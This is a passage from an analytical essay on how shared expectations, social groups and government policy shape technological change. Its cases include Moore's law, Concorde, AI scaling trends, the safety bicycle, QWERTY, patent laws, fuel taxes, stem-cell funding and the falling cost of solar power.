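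Kurzweil's reply has some force. Four rescues in a row do not look like luck, and cheap chips probably encouraged people to invent new uses for them. Tuomi partly concedes this when he says that the industry "actively and aggressively created markets". But past favourable conditions do not guarantee future ones. Kurzweil gives a reason to expect that customers and investors will continue to support the industry, but the trend still depends on them, as Tuomi argued.

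Tuomi also predicted that the industry's self-sustaining growth was about to end, because computing had grown to more than a couple of per cent of national economies and demand would begin to constrain it. He was right that growth would slow, but the cost of computation kept falling quickly for more than a decade before it did. Demand was probably not the main cause of the slowdown. The physical limits of small transistors, which he had paid little attention to, were a large part of the reason.

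Tuomi rejected the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy but recorded one of the best examples of it. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall. The low prices brought large orders, which helped bring down the cost. According to Tuomi, the industry came to accept this way of doing business as an axiom and kept "falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold. Perhaps few of these firms cared about an exact doubling time, since they needed only to believe that costs would soon be much lower.

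### Did physics do the work?

The rival explanation is that shrinking transistors paid so well that chip makers would have done it even if nobody had predicted it. As things get smaller, Moore said at a symposium of the National Academies, "everything gets better simultaneously". Halving a transistor's length and width lets a manufacturer fit four times as many on the same piece of silicon. For decades the smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. A company that could make them could sell a better and cheaper product, whatever its competitors believed about the future.

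According to Mody, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks Moore's law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock takes the opposite view. He compares Moore's law to an act of Congress and says the industry's leading institutions agreed to uphold it because it was useful. Mody's view is closer to Brock's, but he accepts that materials limit how fast people can learn to make things smaller.

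The two explanations predict different outcomes once shrinking transistors stops bringing the same gains. If progress depends mainly on belief, it should continue for as long as the industry stays confident, whereas if it depends mainly on physics, it should slow even while everyone still believes in the timetable. Clock speeds support the physics explanation, since they stopped rising much after 2005 although the roadmap was still in force. Transistor counts are less clear evidence. Manufacturers went on adding transistors for years and found other uses for them, such as putting several processors on one chip, but they might have done so without a roadmap, since more transistors still made a better product.

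Physics explains why companies would shrink transistors, but not why dozens of them would be ready for the same generation in the same year. A toolmaker that spends heavily on a machine three years too early may go bankrupt, so without a common date each supplier has a reason to wait for the others. I therefore think physics mostly explains why large improvements were possible, and shared expectations partly explain how soon the industry made them. It is hard to say how much sooner, because there was no chip industry without Moore's law to compare against.

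### Why confident expectations fail

Shared belief is not enough by itself, because it has not worked for other technologies or for other predictions about chips. In 1983 Intel's customers said they would need three times as many chips as Intel had ever thought it could make. The whole industry built factories as fast as it could, and Intel licensed its 80286 processor to AMD, Fujitsu, Siemens and IBM to help meet demand. Actual demand was about a third of what customers had forecast. Prices collapsed in late 1984, and Intel dismissed a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories.

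This was the same industry, with the same competition and fear of being left behind, but the forecast was self-defeating. Each customer's optimism led manufacturers to add capacity, but the extra capacity could not make anyone buy a computer. Suppliers can make a forecast of their own output come true by working harder, but they cannot do the same for a forecast of demand. Moore's law was mostly a forecast of output, but even then a firm that could not make money by keeping up with it could stop. Around the time of the crash, Intel had a leading design for a one-megabit memory chip, but it left the memory business rather than spend the $400 million on new facilities that it needed to sell the chip in quantity.

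Supersonic passenger flight failed on a larger scale. In The Technium, Kelly describes a curve of rising speeds, drawn before the space age, that put the first satellite and the Moon landing much earlier than most enthusiasts expected. He asks whether the curve was self-fulfilling or revealed something deep in technology. Aircraft seemed to be on a similar path. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. In June 1963 Pan Am took options on it, and within days President Kennedy announced an American competitor. Other airlines reserved places in line for both aircraft because they could not risk being the slow carrier on a route. This followed the cycle Van Lente and Rip describe, with promises, public budgets, specifications and rivals who reinforced one another's confidence.

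Concorde entered service, but supersonic passenger travel never grew into an industry. The aircraft burned far more fuel per passenger than a large subsonic jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most populated land. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic project in 1971, and airlines cancelled most of their Concorde options after Pan Am gave up its own in 1973. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde regularly, with a combined fleet of 14, until 2003.

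Shared expectations may have worked for chips but not for supersonic flight because chips earned money sooner and more reliably. A new generation of chips took a few years and usually earned enough to fund the next, so people who believed in the trend soon saw returns. Supporters of supersonic flight waited more than a decade for the first ticket sale, and then found that the product lost money without government help. Shared expectations can sustain investment in a technology before it brings in revenue, but only if the revenue comes fairly soon or someone is willing to keep funding it.

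*Biomass boom or bubble?*, a study of a method for turning plant matter into fuel gas, also notes that expectations drive a technology's early development because its performance is still poor. It traces where the expectations for this method came from and how they faded. Studies of failures like this one help correct the bias toward successes, since people rarely describe an abandoned trajectory as a law.

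### AI trend lines as investment targets

Published trends in AI now play a similar role in some investors' reasoning. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that this had held over many orders of magnitude. He added that the cost of using AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, which he compared favourably with Moore's law. Given these trends and the economic value he expected from better models, he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so because his company was raising money, but promises in van Lente and Rip's account also come from people who stand to gain from them.

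Fear of falling behind is just as visible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of building too slowly was greater. A chip executive in the 1990s could have said much the same about missing a generation of chips.

Governments have made promises as well. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite an earlier comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and the researchers who compared them argued that this creates a "lock-in" in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. Because the comparison covers only what governments said they believed, it cannot show that they would have spent less if they had believed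 something else.

Moore's law also differs from the relationship Altman described because it gave a date, which a supplier could use to decide when to have a machine ready. Altman's relationship gives the expected return on a larger budget, so using it to forecast a particular year requires an assumption about how fast spending will grow. Other AI trends do have dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Spending on AI rose steeply over the same six years, so the effects of time and effort are hard to separate, as they were in the cost curves that Nagy and colleagues studied.

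There is fair evidence that AI trend lines help to justify investment, but much less that they coordinate suppliers as the semiconductor roadmap did. Companies that build data centres have to order chips and electricity years before they know how many customers they will have. If they predict AI's abilities correctly but overestimate demand, they could end up like Intel in 1984, which had working technology but had to close factories.

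## How rival groups settle which design wins

Chip makers could work to a shared timetable because they agreed on what made a chip better. People often disagree about what would make a newer technology better, and may not even agree on what it is for. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker developed an approach called the social construction of technology to explain how people come to agree.

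The approach known as the social construction of technology takes its main rule from the sociology of science. The rule requires a researcher to explain accepted and rejected theories in the same way, without saying that scientists accepted a theory because it was true. For machines, this means that "it worked better" cannot explain why a design won, because the rival groups disagreed about what working well meant.

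Pinch and Bijker's explanation has three steps. First, the researcher identifies the groups whose members attach the same meaning to a machine, and asks what problem each group has with it. Second, the researcher looks at the designs inventors offer to solve these problems, which often conflict because a change that pleases one group annoys another. Third, the contest ends when the groups regard their problems as solved, whether or not anyone has solved them, and accept one design. Pinch and Bijker also wanted to connect each group's views to wider politics and culture, but in 1984 they only sketched how.

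### From the high-wheeler to the safety bicycle

Their main example is the bicycle. The high-wheeler, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, had pedals that turned the front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider one wheel circumference, which was about 4.5 metres on a late model with a 56-inch wheel. A rider who wanted to go faster without pedalling faster needed a bigger wheel.

The young men "of means and nerve" who rode these machines for sport were happy with that, and makers built them larger wheels. Women and older men saw the machine as dangerous, because the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the wheel and a brick in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Women also faced moral objections. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on Sunday. Pinch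 and Bijker also count the people who pushed sticks into cyclists' wheels as a group with its own view of the bicycle.

Inventors who worried about the high-wheeler's safety lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a chain-driven rear wheel, like a modern bicycle, but it failed commercially. Others relied on persuasion. An advertisement for the Facile, a slightly lower high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew its height and the rider's forward position were still a problem.

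Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process lasting from 1879 to 1898. By the end, everyone took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. They suggest judging roughly how settled a design is by how little people have to specify when they talk about it.

The air tyre took an unusual route to acceptance. John Boyd Dunlop, who patented it in 1888, offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think they had a vibration problem. Most engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads and to be hard to keep inflated, and the public thought it looked ridiculous. Other makers dealt with vibration by putting springs in the frame, and were still selling such frames in 1896.

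Racers then began to use the air tyre, and Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre* records William Hume's wins on it in May 1889. Spectators laughed when the tyre first appeared on the track, but stopped when it beat everything else. Race officials soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start over low bicycles with air tyres, and before long every serious racer used air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. Sporting cyclists never accepted that they needed a cure for vibration, but they adopted the tyre because it made them faster.

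### Clayton's challenge

Historians of cycling were more critical. Nick Clayton, who edited the Veteran-Cycle Club's journal *The Boneshaker*, attacked Bijker's version at a conference in 1999. Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie, who edited the proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, called Clayton's list of inaccuracies devastating. In *SCOT: Does It Answer?* (2002), published in *Technology and Culture*, Clayton argued that Pinch and Bijker had relied on unreliable secondary histories and built a theory on the mistakes in them. Bijker and Pinch replied in *SCOT Answers, Other Questions* (2002), accepting some of his corrections but denying that these damaged the theory.

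Their reply is partly fair, since they had offered the bicycle in 1984 as an illustration. But if the bicycle only illustrates the theory, the evidence for it has to come from other cases. The geographer Norcliffe adds in *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry* that the theory's concepts are so general that a doubtful use of them is hard to refute.

The press of the time supports the outline of the air tyre story. *Extraordinary Cycling*, a newspaper article from December 1890, reports that the tyre was heavily abused when it first appeared, and credits it with a remarkable rise in speed. *Cycling Corner* (1901) adds that Dunlop had no idea how important his tyre was. It tells a similar story about the chain drive, whose inventor meant only to make cycling safer. By its account, the extra speed astonished everyone, and many experienced riders kept buying tall machines for a year or two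 because they did not believe the chain drive was faster.

These articles also suggest a more ordinary reason why the low bicycle won. It could go faster than the high-wheeler, which was what the high-wheeler's own riders cared about, and it was safer. A chain lets a small wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel that turns twice carries the rider as far as a 56-inch wheel that turns once. The rider's leg length no longer limits the gear. Pinch and Bijker answer that nothing forced people to judge a bicycle by races, because speed may not be its most important quality and a track is unlike a road. That is true, but once riders had chosen to judge bicycles by speed, they could not negotiate which one was faster.

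Pinch and Bijker also leave out how the engineers came to accept the air tyre, saying that this is "another story". The omission is serious because the engineers had made technical objections, and they are the group whose minds a technical demonstration is most likely to have changed.

The idea of closure has problems too. Norcliffe points out that bicycles still mean different things in China and the United States, and suspects that closure may never happen. Cox (2018), in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, complains that popular accounts now treat the arrival of the safety bicycle as the end of bicycle development.

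### Noble's machine tools

Victorian cyclists could choose their own bicycles, but factory managers can order workers to use particular machines. The American historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that this power affected how engineers automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts.

After the Second World War, engineers had two promising methods for automating machine tools. General Electric and other firms developed the first, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A skilled machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. In the second method, numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the cutting path from a drawing and gave it to the machine as numbers. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, won Air Force money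 for this approach in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control because it took decisions about the speed and order of cuts away from unionised machinists and gave them to office staff. With record-playback, the machinist still set the pace, since the tape could only repeat what he had done. The Air Force then created a market for numerical control by paying for more than a hundred machines for its contractors' factories. It also supported a programming language that needed computers few small workshops could afford. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959.

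One explanation is that numerical control won because it could make parts that record-playback could not. A machinist cannot steer a cutter smoothly in three directions at once along a curved surface, so for such a part there is no performance to record. New military aircraft needed many such parts. Record-playback also copied the machinist's mistakes, and any design change required a new recording, whereas a programmer could edit the numbers.

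Numerical control's advantage with complex shapes explains well why the Air Force wanted it, but not why firms neglected record-playback for the simpler parts that most workshops made. At the end of the 1970s, numerically controlled machines were still only a few per cent of the machine tools in American factories, so that advantage had not made them the best purchase for everyone. Recording a worker's movements was also workable, as manufacturers later showed when they taught paint-spraying robots by leading the robot's arm through the job.

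It is harder to show that managers wanted control for its own sake. Noble found managers and engineers who said they wanted it, but a manager who only wanted cheaper parts might also have tried to rely less on expensive machinists. Numerical control disappointed managers who hoped to do without machinists, because someone on the factory floor still had to notice a faulty program before it ruined the part. So Noble makes a good case that a powerful customer and powerful managers decided which method received money, but a weaker case that the losing method would have served industry equally well.

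### The keyboard dispute

A design can also win by getting ahead early. This is path dependence, and its best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard.

The economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) describes how the QWERTY keyboard layout became standard. Christopher Sholes and his partners arranged the letters in the early 1870s, partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. When touch typing spread, typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew. Later typewriters no longer jammed in the same way, but the layout stayed. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s which found that retraining a group of typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

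The economist Brian Arthur (1989) modelled how an early lead can decide such a contest. Suppose a typist values layout B $50 more than layout A when both have the same number of users, and each extra user makes a layout worth 5 cents more to her. Once A is ahead by more than 1,000 users, she chooses A. If buyers with different tastes arrive in random order, one layout eventually gains such a lead by luck. From then on everybody buys it, including people who would have preferred the other.

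The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked David's evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had treated the typists on the two keyboards differently, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, seemed to have been involved in the trials. In a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further training than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Later studies estimated the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at only about 2 to 6 per cent.

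The Navy reported that retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself in ten days. If so, a large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, without waiting for other firms to switch. Few did, which suggests that the gain was small. Dvorak's supporters have also accused Strong of bias, and the old trials were tiny, so nobody knows exactly how the two keyboards compare. But QWERTY is poor evidence that people get stuck with a much worse technology.

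The history of the QWERTY keyboard suggests that people can get stuck with an arbitrary design. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute how much the layout slows typists, but not that it has lasted. If it slows typing by only a few per cent, early luck determined the arrangement of the letters but made almost no difference to the progress of office work.

### Winner's objection

The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a different objection to the theory in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He asked who decides which groups are relevant. A researcher who studies the people arguing about a design will find those who already have a say in it, but may overlook people whom the technology will affect but nobody consulted. Winner also complained that researchers who use the theory explain where a design came from but say little about how it affected people's lives.

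His earlier essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) illustrates the point. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that was expensive and suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An accurate study of how engineers, plant breeders and large growers agreed on the machine could still leave out the farm workers.

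Pinch and Bijker have a partial defence, since they included women whom convention kept off the high-wheeler. Their method also allows researchers to look for other excluded groups. But people with little influence leave fewer advertisements, patents and letters to magazines, so the method makes them easy to miss. For instance, the 1984 account does not mention disabled riders, although *Disability and cycling technology* (Norcliffe, Buliung and colleagues, 2022) describes cycles designed both for and by disabled people.

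The theory also has trouble with unequal power. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, draw on political economy and the sociology of organisations to explain how social structures influence design. Noble's case shows why such an explanation is needed. Managers and machinists gave automation different meanings, but managers could also buy the machines and dismiss the machinists. Bijker himself turned to questions of power and democracy in the 1990s, according to Maastricht University.

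### Choosing a design and getting a technology

These cases support Carrico's claim that people contest technical change, and they are good evidence that social groups influence its direction. They are much weaker evidence about whether a whole class of technology arrives, partly because of how scholars choose them. Each study begins when several versions of a machine already exist or nearly work, so it can show why one version beat another, but it includes no society where nobody built any of them.

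Where these cases offer any evidence, it suggests that the technology would have arrived anyway. Record-playback worked before the Air Force paid for numerical control, so factories would probably have had some kind of automatic machine tool without it. Bicycles are a similar case. In 1861 local promoters gave two sewing-machine makers premises and £2,000 to set up in Coventry, and later that decade their company happened to get an order for bicycles from Paris. By 1880 the city had 14 cycle makers and was the world's largest centre of the industry. But Norcliffe notes that London, Birmingham and Paris also had bicycle industries in the 1870s. Without Coventry's luck, cyclists would probably have bought their bicycles elsewhere. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, has gathered broader evidence on path dependence.

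The contest may have slightly affected when the safety bicycle caught on. Lawson's chain-driven bicycle failed in 1879, and similar machines sold well only from the mid-1880s, so the fashion for high wheels arguably delayed the safety bicycle by several years. But Herlihy argues in *Bicycle* that the manufacture of high-wheelers laid the technical and social foundation for the safety bicycle, in which case the fashion may have helped. Either way, the effect was on one product, so we can't use it to judge the pace of engineering as a whole.

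The choice of design had a clearer effect on adoption, since far more people could ride a safety bicycle than a high-wheeler. A forecaster in 1875 could have correctly predicted faster cycling by 1900 but wrongly expected ever larger front wheels, and that mistake would probably have led them to greatly underestimate how many people would ride. Forecasts of a general capability depend less on which design wins than forecasts of a particular machine do. Kurzweil's measure, the computing power that a dollar buys, has this advantage because it applies to any kind of computer.

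## How laws and public money change what gets invented

Governments can influence which machines get designed, whereas the cyclists and factory managers chose between machines that already existed. If a government taxes petrol heavily, a car maker can expect to sell more electric cars, so it hires battery engineers instead of engine specialists. Laws, prices and budgets change how much different lines of research pay, and researchers move towards the ones that pay better. Economists call this directed technical change.

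The economist John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) distinguishes the effect of high prices, which draw inventors towards scarce inputs, from the effect of large markets, which draw them towards widely used ones. The two can conflict, and in Acemoglu's model market size has the stronger effect when buyers can easily substitute one input for the other.

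The American Civil War cut British mills off from the cotton of the southern states, so they turned to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and harder to process. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) shows that inventors responded with machinery suited to the Indian fibre. Total invention need not have risen, since the engineers who worked on Indian cotton may have stopped working on something else. A study that finds more invention in a favoured field therefore also has to show where the inventors came from before it can conclude that total invention rose.

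### Patents at the world's fairs

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for some years in return for publishing how it works. Economists often measure invention by counting patents, but this doesn't work for countries without them. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser (2005) instead counted exhibits, using nearly 15,000 innovations from the catalogues of London's Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 and Philadelphia's Centennial Exhibition of 1876. National committees chose the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented. Switzerland had no patent law in either year, Denmark had only rudimentary protection in 1851, and the Netherlands abolished its patents in 1869.

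Inventors without patents can still protect some inventions by keeping them secret, and Moser modelled the choice between the two in a 2003 working paper. If an invention earns £100 a year until rivals can copy it, a 14-year patent is worth £1,400, ignoring interest. A secret with a 50% chance of surviving each year is worth about £200 on average, and one with a 95% chance is worth about £2,000. Rivals can take a reaping machine apart, so its inventor needs the patent. But 12 experts at the London fair failed to reconstruct a watch spring by the Swiss maker F. Lutz. In this example, a country without patents cuts the reaper inventor's payoff from £1,400 to £200 while the spring maker's stays at £2,000, which gives inventors a reason to switch from machinery to instruments.

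The exhibits fit this reasoning. Scientific instruments, including watches, made up 27% of Swiss exhibits and 23% of Danish ones in 1851, but only 8% of British ones. British exhibitors mentioned a patent for fewer than one in ten of their instruments and for almost four in ten of their manufacturing machines. The total number of exhibits did not clearly depend on patents. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, second only to Belgium with 117, and Denmark's 37 was the median.

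This is suggestive, but Moser had only a few small countries without patents to study. Geneva was also making watches long before 1851. A country whose main industry relies on secrecy has little reason to adopt patents, so the industry may also have influenced the law.

The Netherlands looks like a better test, because it abolished patents for political reasons between the two fairs. Food processing, another industry where secrecy worked well, then rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits to about 36%. But it also rose in countries with patents, from about 4% to nearly 16% by Moser's estimates, so the Dutch share grew by more percentage points but by a smaller multiple. Dutch firms could also freely copy foreign inventions. Two of them began making margarine in 1871 using a process that a French chemist had patented in France. The success of a few small countries therefore doesn't show that the world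 would invent as much if every country gave up patents.

Patent law had so little visible effect on the total amount of invention partly because most inventors did without patents. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, found that 89% of the British exhibits at the 1851 world's fair had no patent. Some evidence suggests that granting fewer patents increased the total, contrary to the usual argument for patents. Prussia annexed several German states in 1866 and imposed its own patent law, under which officials granted far fewer patents. Donges and Selgert (2021) found that the number of world's fair exhibits rose after the change, and they credit stronger competition and a freer spread of knowledge. However, the rise may not reflect more invention, since exhibitors in the annexed states may have shown in public what they could no longer patent.

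### Fuel prices and car engines

Patent counts are more useful when patent law stays fixed and something else changes. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues sorted car patents from 80 countries into "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Every car maker faces the same world oil price, but fuel taxes differ widely between countries. The researchers therefore calculated a fuel price for each firm by averaging national prices, weighted by where the firm had sought patents in the past, which is a rough guide to where it sells cars. They could then compare firms exposed to a rise in one country's fuel tax with firms that sold mostly elsewhere.

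When fuel prices were 10% higher, firms filed roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to continue in the direction they had already taken, so a firm with many engine patents was likely to file more. Because of this path dependence, the longer governments wait to raise the price of fuel, the more engine research they have to overcome.

These percentages don't imply more invention overall. After such a price rise, a firm with 300 dirty patents and 100 clean ones would have 282 and 110, a total of 392 instead of 400. The firm may still be better off, because patents differ greatly in value. Countries that tax petrol heavily may also regulate exhaust fumes or subsidise electric cars, and researchers can allow for such policies only as far as they can measure them.

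### The limit on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed. Scientists value these cells because they can turn into any kind of tissue, but deriving a new line destroys an embryo. The policy banned nothing, and states and private donors could still pay for work on new lines if laboratories kept it separate from federally funded work. Federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research first reached scientists under this policy.

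*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compares how the American share of follow-on work changed in embryonic stem cell research, which was restricted, and in research on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, which was not. The study traced later papers that cited 16 early papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. Both fields took off in 1998 after American breakthroughs, and few scientists could easily move from one to the other.

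American follow-on work on stem cells fell 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, relative to other countries. The shortfall shrank to 29% on average between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. Among the top universities, Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The shortfall was also smaller among American scientists who worked with foreign colleagues.

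The drop had already reached 51% in 2001, even though Bush didn't speak until August and a paper usually takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. That is plausible, but it means the estimates mix the effect of the rule with the effect of not knowing what the rule would be.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells. American scientists had contributed to 34% of them, compared with 29% of other stem-cell papers over the same years and 34% of papers on RNA interference. The team therefore found no significant effect on the national total. The two studies can be reconciled because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the field's first five years, so a slump in those years hardly affects the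 total for the decade.

Funding from American state governments, which totalled $250 million in 2007, changed where embryonic stem-cell research took place. Publications rose quickly in states that had begun funding it in 2005 or 2006 and fell in those that never did. California accounted for 30% of the American papers. Tighter national rules seem to have had a larger effect. The countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, took part in 11% of embryonic stem-cell papers but 28% of other stem-cell papers. The public attitudes that produced the rules may also have discouraged scientists, however.

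It is less clear whether research fell worldwide. Furman and colleagues report no significant change in worldwide work on embryonic stem cells relative to RNA interference. But their model estimates the American effect separately, so this figure describes the other countries. If those countries did about as much research as expected while American laboratories did much less, the world total fell for a few years. A modest increase abroad could still have gone undetected.

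Counting citations to the early papers also leaves out work that took an entirely different route. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and the following year it did the same with human cells. Yamanaka had wanted to avoid using embryos. A count of embryonic stem-cell research would leave out this discovery, arguably the most important in the field that decade.

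### Research for the Second World War

Wartime governments can raise research spending far faster than peacetime ones. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development, run by the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,000 contracts worth roughly half a billion dollars at the time. The money paid for work on radar, explosives, medicines and much else.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used records of every invention that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded during World War II. They compared places that did a lot of this work in a given technology with places that did less, before and after the war. Patenting in the heavily funded places pulled ahead and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, and those places also gained more high-tech firms and jobs. The contracts ended soon after the war, so decades of continued growth suggest that the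 research clusters had become self-sustaining.

A cluster can grow by attracting engineers who would have worked somewhere else, and comparing places can't distinguish that from new activity. Gross and Sampat also looked at American invention as a whole and found a lasting shift towards the technologies the office had funded. This is their strongest national result, and it concerns the direction of invention. It is compatible with Field's doubts about wartime production, since a war may teach a country little about making consumer goods and still leave it with a larger electronics industry.

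The war clearly sped up particular inventions. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but nobody could produce it in quantity. In March 1942, American doctors used about half of the country's supply on one patient. The government then brought competing drug companies together with agricultural scientists in Peoria, Illinois, who knew how to grow moulds in bulk. They learned to grow the mould in deep tanks and found a more productive strain on a cantaloupe. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies had about 2.3 million doses.

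Drug companies would probably have managed this eventually in peacetime, since the demand was obvious, but it is hard to believe they would have done it in two years. The same government moved many scientists off their own research, and nobody has a good estimate of what they would have discovered.

### How solar panels became cheap

Public support helped solar power develop over decades. In 1954 Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon cell that turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. The cell cost far too much for ordinary use, but satellites need a light power source that needs no fuel, so the American space programme became an early customer. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government paid for research and bought panels in batches, testing each one so that manufacturers could learn what had failed. The Reagan administration then cut the budget sharply.

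Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) concludes that no single country was responsible for the fall in the price of solar power. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, at first paying about half the cost. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price of power. Chinese companies built enormous factories to meet the demand, with help from local governments and state banks. Some of their founders and engineers had trained in Martin Green's laboratory in Sydney, which Australian public money supported. Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) puts the price of panels at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

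This fall is hard to divide among its causes because their effects overlap. A panel's cost per watt is its cost per square metre divided by its watts per square metre. If the cost per square metre halves and the watts per square metre double, the cost per watt falls by 75%. Either change alone would have cut it by 50%, so the separate savings add up to 100%, which is more than the actual fall, and analysts need a rule for dividing the overlap.

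Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, applied such a rule to the years from 1980 to 2012, when the cost of a solar panel fell by about 97%. They first measured physical and commercial changes, such as the price of silicon, the amount used in each panel and the size of factories. Greater efficiency in turning light into electricity accounted for almost a quarter of the decline, more than any other change. They then attributed each change to research if it needed a laboratory, to learning by doing if it came from routine manufacturing, or to economies of scale if it came from bigger plants.

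Research, public and private, contributed most to the fall in solar panel costs over the whole period, but after 2001 economies of scale became almost as important. Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, because companies built bigger factories and did more research of their own when they expected to sell more panels. That estimate depends on a judgement about what firms would have done without subsidies. Some customers, such as the owners of remote telephone stations, would have bought panels anyway, but they were a small market. It is difficult to see who would have paid for the giant factories of the 2000s if Germany had not.

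Subsidies lowered solar panel prices unevenly. In the mid-2000s, demand outran the supply of purified silicon, and prices stopped falling for several years. They dropped steeply once new silicon plants opened.

Official forecasts missed most of this. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Economist's *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (2024). The world passed that figure in 2016. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the models that climate researchers use to plan emissions cuts. The average projected fall between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, costs fall by 23% at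 the average projected rate and by 80% at the actual rate.

These errors had technical and political causes. Many of the models assumed a minimum cost for solar power and a limit on how fast it could spread, and both assumptions turned out to be much too cautious. The International Energy Agency also bases its main scenarios on policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and says that these scenarios are not forecasts. Governments kept adding new support, so scenarios that left it out were bound to underestimate solar power's growth. People who simply extended the cost trend did better, although they did not try to model German politics. They benefited because whenever one government lost interest in supporting solar power, another took its place.

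In his essay *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that technology does not follow a fixed course, and he uses renewable energy as a leading example of a technology that people steered. He is right that governments and investors kept the industry alive before it could compete. But he overstates its progress when he puts renewables at close to half of electricity production. They produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and much of that came from old hydroelectric dams.

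The research that made solar power cheap may have displaced other research. Popp and Newell (*Where does energy R&D come from?*, 2012) found no sign that energy research drew money away from other industries. But when individual firms patented more in alternative energy, they patented less in other fields. Popp and Newell thought the firms were pursuing profits rather than running out of money, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. Later inventors cited the alternative energy patents more often than the firms' other patents, so the shift may have been worthwhile.

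### Why the overall rate is harder to measure

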